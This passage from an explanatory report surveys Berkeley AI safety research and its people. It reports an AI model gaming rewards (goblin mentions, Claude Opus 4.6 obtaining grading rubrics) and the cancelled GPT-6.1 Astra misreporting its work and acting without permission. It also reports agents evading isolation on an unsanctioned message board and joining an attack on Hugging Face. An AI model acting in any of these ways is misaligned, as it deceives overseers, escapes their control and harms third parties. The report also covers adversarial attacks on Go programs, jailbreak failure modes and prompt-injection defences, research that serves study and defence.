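| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
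| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The improvement is large for glucose and small for RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the true reward, which designers usually lack. In the pandemic simulation, all the penalised policies stayed far below what was achievable. Like inverse reward design, the approach discourages unfamiliar behaviour even when it is good. This team treated the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the flaw in the proxy, the reverse of Pan's choice.

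A case from 2026 fits the definition well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the nonprofit MIRI, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of the outputs to train further models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively. In ordinary replies, an occasional goblin probably did go with the playful style OpenAI wanted, but under optimisation, mentioning goblins stopped being a reliable sign of that style. In Pan's terms, the reward model used one concept in place of another, as the traffic designers used speed in place of commute time.

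The evidence for Pan's warning about capability is more mixed. Rogero finds that newer models hack in more sophisticated ways. For example, the evaluator METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, using elaborate methods to obtain the grading rubric. But studies conflict on whether more capable models hack more often, and one found that they hack less often. These cases also suggest that verifiable rewards still leave a proxy to exploit, since passing a test is a proxy for working code.

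### Opponents that find the weak spot

A policy trained with a good reward can also fail if someone searches for its mistakes. In the Berkeley paper *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between simulated robots, such as a runner trying to get past a blocker. They froze one robot's policy and used PPO to train an opponent against it, with less than 3% as much training as the frozen policy had received.

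In the running contest, a normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial one won 86%, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, without physically blocking it. But with the position hidden, the runner lost to a normal blocker 78% of the time. The attack was also less reliable in sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match. Further training protected an agent against the adversary it had trained against, but the researchers could then train a new adversary to beat it.

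These victims were far from superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether stronger systems are safer, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The team included researchers from MIT, Berkeley and the nonprofit FAR AI. Their adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer.

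The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It exploits KataGo's errors in evaluating large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses such a group. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like these. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one defended version. After more training, it won 47% against the same network with a much deeper search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, most of them at FAR.AI, tested three defences more thoroughly:

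- KataGo's training on known attack positions. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had met, but a new one won 81% with under 5% of the defender's training computation. That was with 512 positions per move, and deeper search helped.
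- A different type of neural network, the vision transformer. It lost to the same kind of attack.

The defences made attacks harder, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the program is far better than any human and a player can only place a stone or pass. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is the cause of the vulnerability, because playing only against copies of itself does little to expose a program's blind spots. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still described the exploits as a known flaw of such programs.

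### Looking for knowledge without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley, looked inside language models instead of relying on their behaviour in ordinary tests, which may mislead. A language model may repeat common errors even when its internal calculations could distinguish them from the truth. Training a detector of truth on labelled examples requires people who know the answers, which is a problem if the model eventually surpasses their knowledge.

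Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. It records the model's internal activations for both, and a small classifier, or probe, converts these into probabilities p and q that each statement is true. Training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving both 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the loss, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. CCS uses no labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Across six models and ten datasets, it was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

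However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features, not just truth, can satisfy this consistency test. For example, a probe might detect whether a character in the prompt would agree with each statement. If the character agrees with exactly one statement in every pair, the probe can get a perfect score by giving that statement a probability of 1 and the other 0. CCS tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. It removes the obvious difference between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

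### Constraints, corruptions and prompt injection

Several other Berkeley projects addressed narrower parts of these problems. In 2017, Joshua Achiam, Abbeel and two colleagues published constrained policy optimization, which takes a TRPO-style update and adds limits on unwanted outcomes, such as collisions, that are measured separately from the reward. This helps if the designer can list those outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the method only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints.

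Also in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. They defeated all ten and urged researchers to test defences against attackers who know how the defence works. Dan Hendrycks worked on accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks. His 2019 benchmark with Thomas Dietterich, ImageNet-C, measures how well image classifiers cope with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and snow, at five levels of severity.

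Similar problems later appeared in chatbots. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a request brings the model's learned goal of following instructions into conflict with safety. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. More data and computation won't necessarily fix either problem, because the first is a conflict between goals and the second can grow as the model gains abilities.

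Wagner also co-wrote SecAlign (2025), one of the prompt-injection defences featured on BAIR's blog. It uses pairs of replies to train a model to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that obeys the injected instruction. The paper reported that, on all five models tested, search-based attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as under the previous best defence. The search ran against the defended model itself, the kind of test Carlini and Wagner had asked for.

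## Where did BAIR's people go, and what did its faculty argue in public?

Most of the students behind these papers have left Berkeley, and many still work on safety. CHAI's people page lists 22 former students, researchers and staff, and gives a later position for nearly all of them. Seven are at Google, OpenAI or Meta, five are professors, and five work for AI safety nonprofits.

### Alumni in safety work

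The page is partly out of date and still lists one graduate, for example, at Cruise, a robotaxi business that General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. Other sources support three of the seven posts in the table below. FAR.AI's *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead* gives Rohin Shah's title at Google DeepMind (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Dragan mentioned in 2023 that Dylan Hadfield-Menell had become a professor at MIT. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, this September. The other four posts are the latest that CHAI gives, and some may have changed.

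| Name | Adviser or group at Berkeley | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | Leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind | FAR.AI, CHAI |
| Adam Gleave | CHAI | Founder of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit | CHAI |
| Dan Hendrycks | Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt | Director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | CHAI, Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell | Professor at MIT | CHAI, Dragan |
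| Lawrence Chan | Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell | Technical staff at METR, which evaluates AI models | CHAI |
| Sam Toyer | Stuart Russell | Model safety team at OpenAI | CHAI |
| Daniel Filan | Stuart Russell | Research manager at MATS, which trains new safety researchers | CHAI |

John Schulman, first author on the TRPO and PPO papers, was Abbeel's doctoral student and helped found OpenAI in 2015, before he had finished his doctorate. He later led much of the reinforcement learning work behind ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, but he left after about six months. He then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

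### The class of 2026

A list of safety alumni will naturally consist of people who stayed in safety. BAIR's 2026 showcase is a better guide to what the lab's graduates usually do, although it may not include all of them. Of the 37 graduates in it, 20 name a specific employer, university or start-up as their next step. Sixteen are going to companies and five to universities, including one who will do both, and none names a safety nonprofit.

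Niklas Lauffer, the class's one safety specialist, is joining Google DeepMind. His research includes evaluating the risks that arise when language-model agents interact. Others worked on related problems. Lisa Dunlap, who audits generative models, is going to Anthropic. Yigit Efe Erginbas, who has studied interpretability and how to test whether models explain their own behaviour accurately, is joining Hudson River Trading. Sampada Deglurkar, who works on safety guarantees for robots, cars and aircraft, was still looking for a research job.

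So companies get many of the people with safety-relevant skills, but not necessarily to do safety work.

### Professors with second jobs

Four of the professors most involved in the research described above also have senior posts elsewhere. Dragan announced in 2023 that she was taking leave from Berkeley to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said that models were becoming more capable and that it was time for her to work on alignment in industry as well. FAR.AI's page on Dragan lists both posts. She seems to have become more concerned about the pace of progress. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI soon, but already worried that narrower systems could have catastrophic side effects. The profile is probably older, since it mentions only her Berkeley post.

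Steinhardt runs Transluce, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024 that builds tools for examining AI systems. Sergey Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose AI for robots, in the same year. Abbeel joined Amazon in August 2024, when it hired the founders of his robotics company, Covariant, and licensed its technology. In December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of its research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He had also spent 2016–17 at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Steinhardt, Levine and Abbeel are formally on leave.

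The case for these moves is that companies decide how to train the most powerful models, and a professor who only publishes papers can't make them change anything. Dragan spent years studying how designers choose the wrong objective, and she now has some influence over the objectives for Gemini. Steinhardt has gained access in another way. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named his organisation, Transluce, in November as one of four outside organisations, including METR, that will examine its work from within. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

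This argument is much weaker for Levine and Abbeel. Their companies hired or backed them mainly to make robots and models more capable, and any safety benefit is incidental.

The argument against these jobs is that the university loses teachers and independent critics. None of the 37 graduates in the showcase names Dragan, Steinhardt or Abbeel as an adviser. Levine advised two, one of whom, Kevin Black, is joining Physical Intelligence. But this is weak evidence that the university is losing teachers, because most of the class probably started their doctorates before any of the four took these jobs. Students who arrived afterwards will provide better evidence, but most of them won't graduate for several years.

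Conflicts of interest are easier to see. Amazon belonged to BAIR's Open Research Commons in 2020, and Abbeel has been a co-director of the lab. If both are still true, he is on both sides of that agreement. An executive at Google or Amazon may also find it awkward to criticise the industry in public. But in May 2024, after joining Google DeepMind, Dragan was a co-author of a paper in *Science* that called for strict regulation of companies like Google.

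### Steinhardt's forecasts

How urgent all this is depends partly on how fast AI improves, and Steinhardt tried to measure how well people can predict that. In 2021 his group paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Hendrycks, Steinhardt and colleagues had created two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, at Berkeley. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to medicine.

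The first results came a year later, and Steinhardt reported them in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasters made their predictions, the best MATH score was about 7%. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress. Only the robustness result fell below the forecast. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than safety. Four benchmarks over one year are too little evidence to establish that, but the failed defences of Go programs two years later fit the pattern.

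In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt predicted that a language model in 2030 would be superhuman at specific tasks, including programming, hacking and mathematics. He expected its developer to be able to run enough copies to do about 1.8 million years of human work in a few months. The copies would also pool what they learned, gaining the equivalent of 2,500 years of human learning in a day.

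With more than three years to go, the first prediction has largely come true. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a model working with one researcher had found a serious flaw in a proposed digital signature standard that experts had reviewed for two years. Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any of the tasks it tested. But Steinhardt had predicted superhuman performance only on particular tasks, not whole jobs.

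Large numbers of agents already work in parallel, sometimes in ways their developers didn't intend. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Pooled learning seems to be further off. Charlie Snell, a member of BAIR's class of 2026, writes in the showcase that when models reason at length about a prompt, they don't retain the results for the next one. He sees turning those results into lasting knowledge as a key open problem.

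### Russell's case for regulation

Russell has done more than any of his Berkeley colleagues to take the argument to governments. In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He proposed an agency to license AI systems and a right for people to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He also proposed a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a compulsory off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event the off-switch rule was meant to address.

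Five Berkeley professors, Russell, Dragan, Abbeel, Song and Trevor Darrell, wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) with 20 others, including Bengio, the first author. They warned that companies were racing to build systems that act autonomously and that people could lose control of them. They wanted developers to be required to show that their systems were safe before using them, and governments to be ready to halt development if necessary. They also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. BAIR, which two of these professors have led, is not obviously different. In one class of 37, one person specialized in safety, or 2.7 percent, though a few short profiles are a rough measure of a lab's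 research.

Russell has since become blunter. In February 2026 he warned that big technology companies were gambling with the future of the human species (Fortune, 2026). He told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives admit an enormous risk, and that some say privately they wish they could stop. One had told him that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because it would make governments regulate. These accounts are hearsay about unnamed people, but they became easier to believe in September, when several of those executives publicly backed Amodei's call to slow development.

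Russell criticised that call too, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article in *The Guardian*. Amodei had compared his plan to the safety car in Formula One, which slows the race without stopping it. Russell replied that a new aeroplane can't carry passengers until it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He distinguished this from slowing down and hoping there will be enough time for the tests. He acknowledged some common ground, since Amodei also wanted safety certificates for models that reach certain levels of ability.

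Russell thinks the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI should be no higher than about one in 100 million per year. He says some company heads put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Such a low risk would seem hard to demonstrate for language models, because nobody fully understands how they work. Taken literally, his standard would probably keep language models off the market. He seems willing to accept that, and argues that people have the right to stop an unacceptably dangerous technology, whatever investors have spent on it.

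Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Pearl saw no sign of a new tendency to "go rogue". "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

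That headline makes his position sound more hopeless than it is. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he regretted using the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also objects to treating alignment as a job that developers finish once and then leave the system to run by itself. He criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person specifies a goal and the machine pursues it. This works for a laboratory robot that can only go to the lift and greet visitors, because its designer can foresee almost everything it might do. In the wider world, it leads to the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his food and family to gold.

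All this is consistent with the assistance game. Air Mail called Russell's alternative a relatively straightforward change of approach. The idea is simple, but the earlier results on faulty models of people suggest that putting it into practice is harder.

### Jordan and Gopnik

Other Berkeley professors think this debate starts in the wrong place. Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist, made that case in *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018). He described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy that showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist told the couple that the spots raised the risk of Down's syndrome to 1 in 20, and that amniocentesis could settle the question but carried roughly a 1 in 300 risk of killing the foetus. Jordan discovered that the statistics came from an older British study whose machine produced less detailed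 images, and concluded that some of the spots were probably noise that the newer machine picked up. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl, but he thought other parents must have lost babies needlessly.

The danger in this story came from people using data without knowing where it came from or whether it still applied, not from a machine with its own goals. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering for systems that combine data, software and human decisions, and complained that the hope of imitating human intelligence was distracting people from it. He also thought such imitation was very far off. Progress in AI has since made that view outdated, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, since a hospital can misuse old statistics however advanced its software is.

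Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, disagrees with Russell about what language models are, even though CHAI lists her as an affiliate. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with writing, print and libraries, which help people use what others have learned. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is about to become a superintelligent agent.

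Gopnik has also tested what this comparison implies. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a stove, a teapot with a round base, or a ruler, which people associate with compasses. Children and adults usually saw that they could trace round the teapot. The models were worse at finding such new uses for objects, but good at identifying which objects usually go together.

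The title of that paper says that children can do things the models "cannot (yet)", and the qualification was wise. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on what one specialist called a completely new construction, so models can now do more than pass on what people already know. Unlike libraries, they also increasingly act on their own. Gopnik's comparison is still useful for thinking about the models' effects on society. It doesn't imply that they need no rules, since print spread lies as well as knowledge, and it took editors, libel laws and other institutions to make it more trustworthy.
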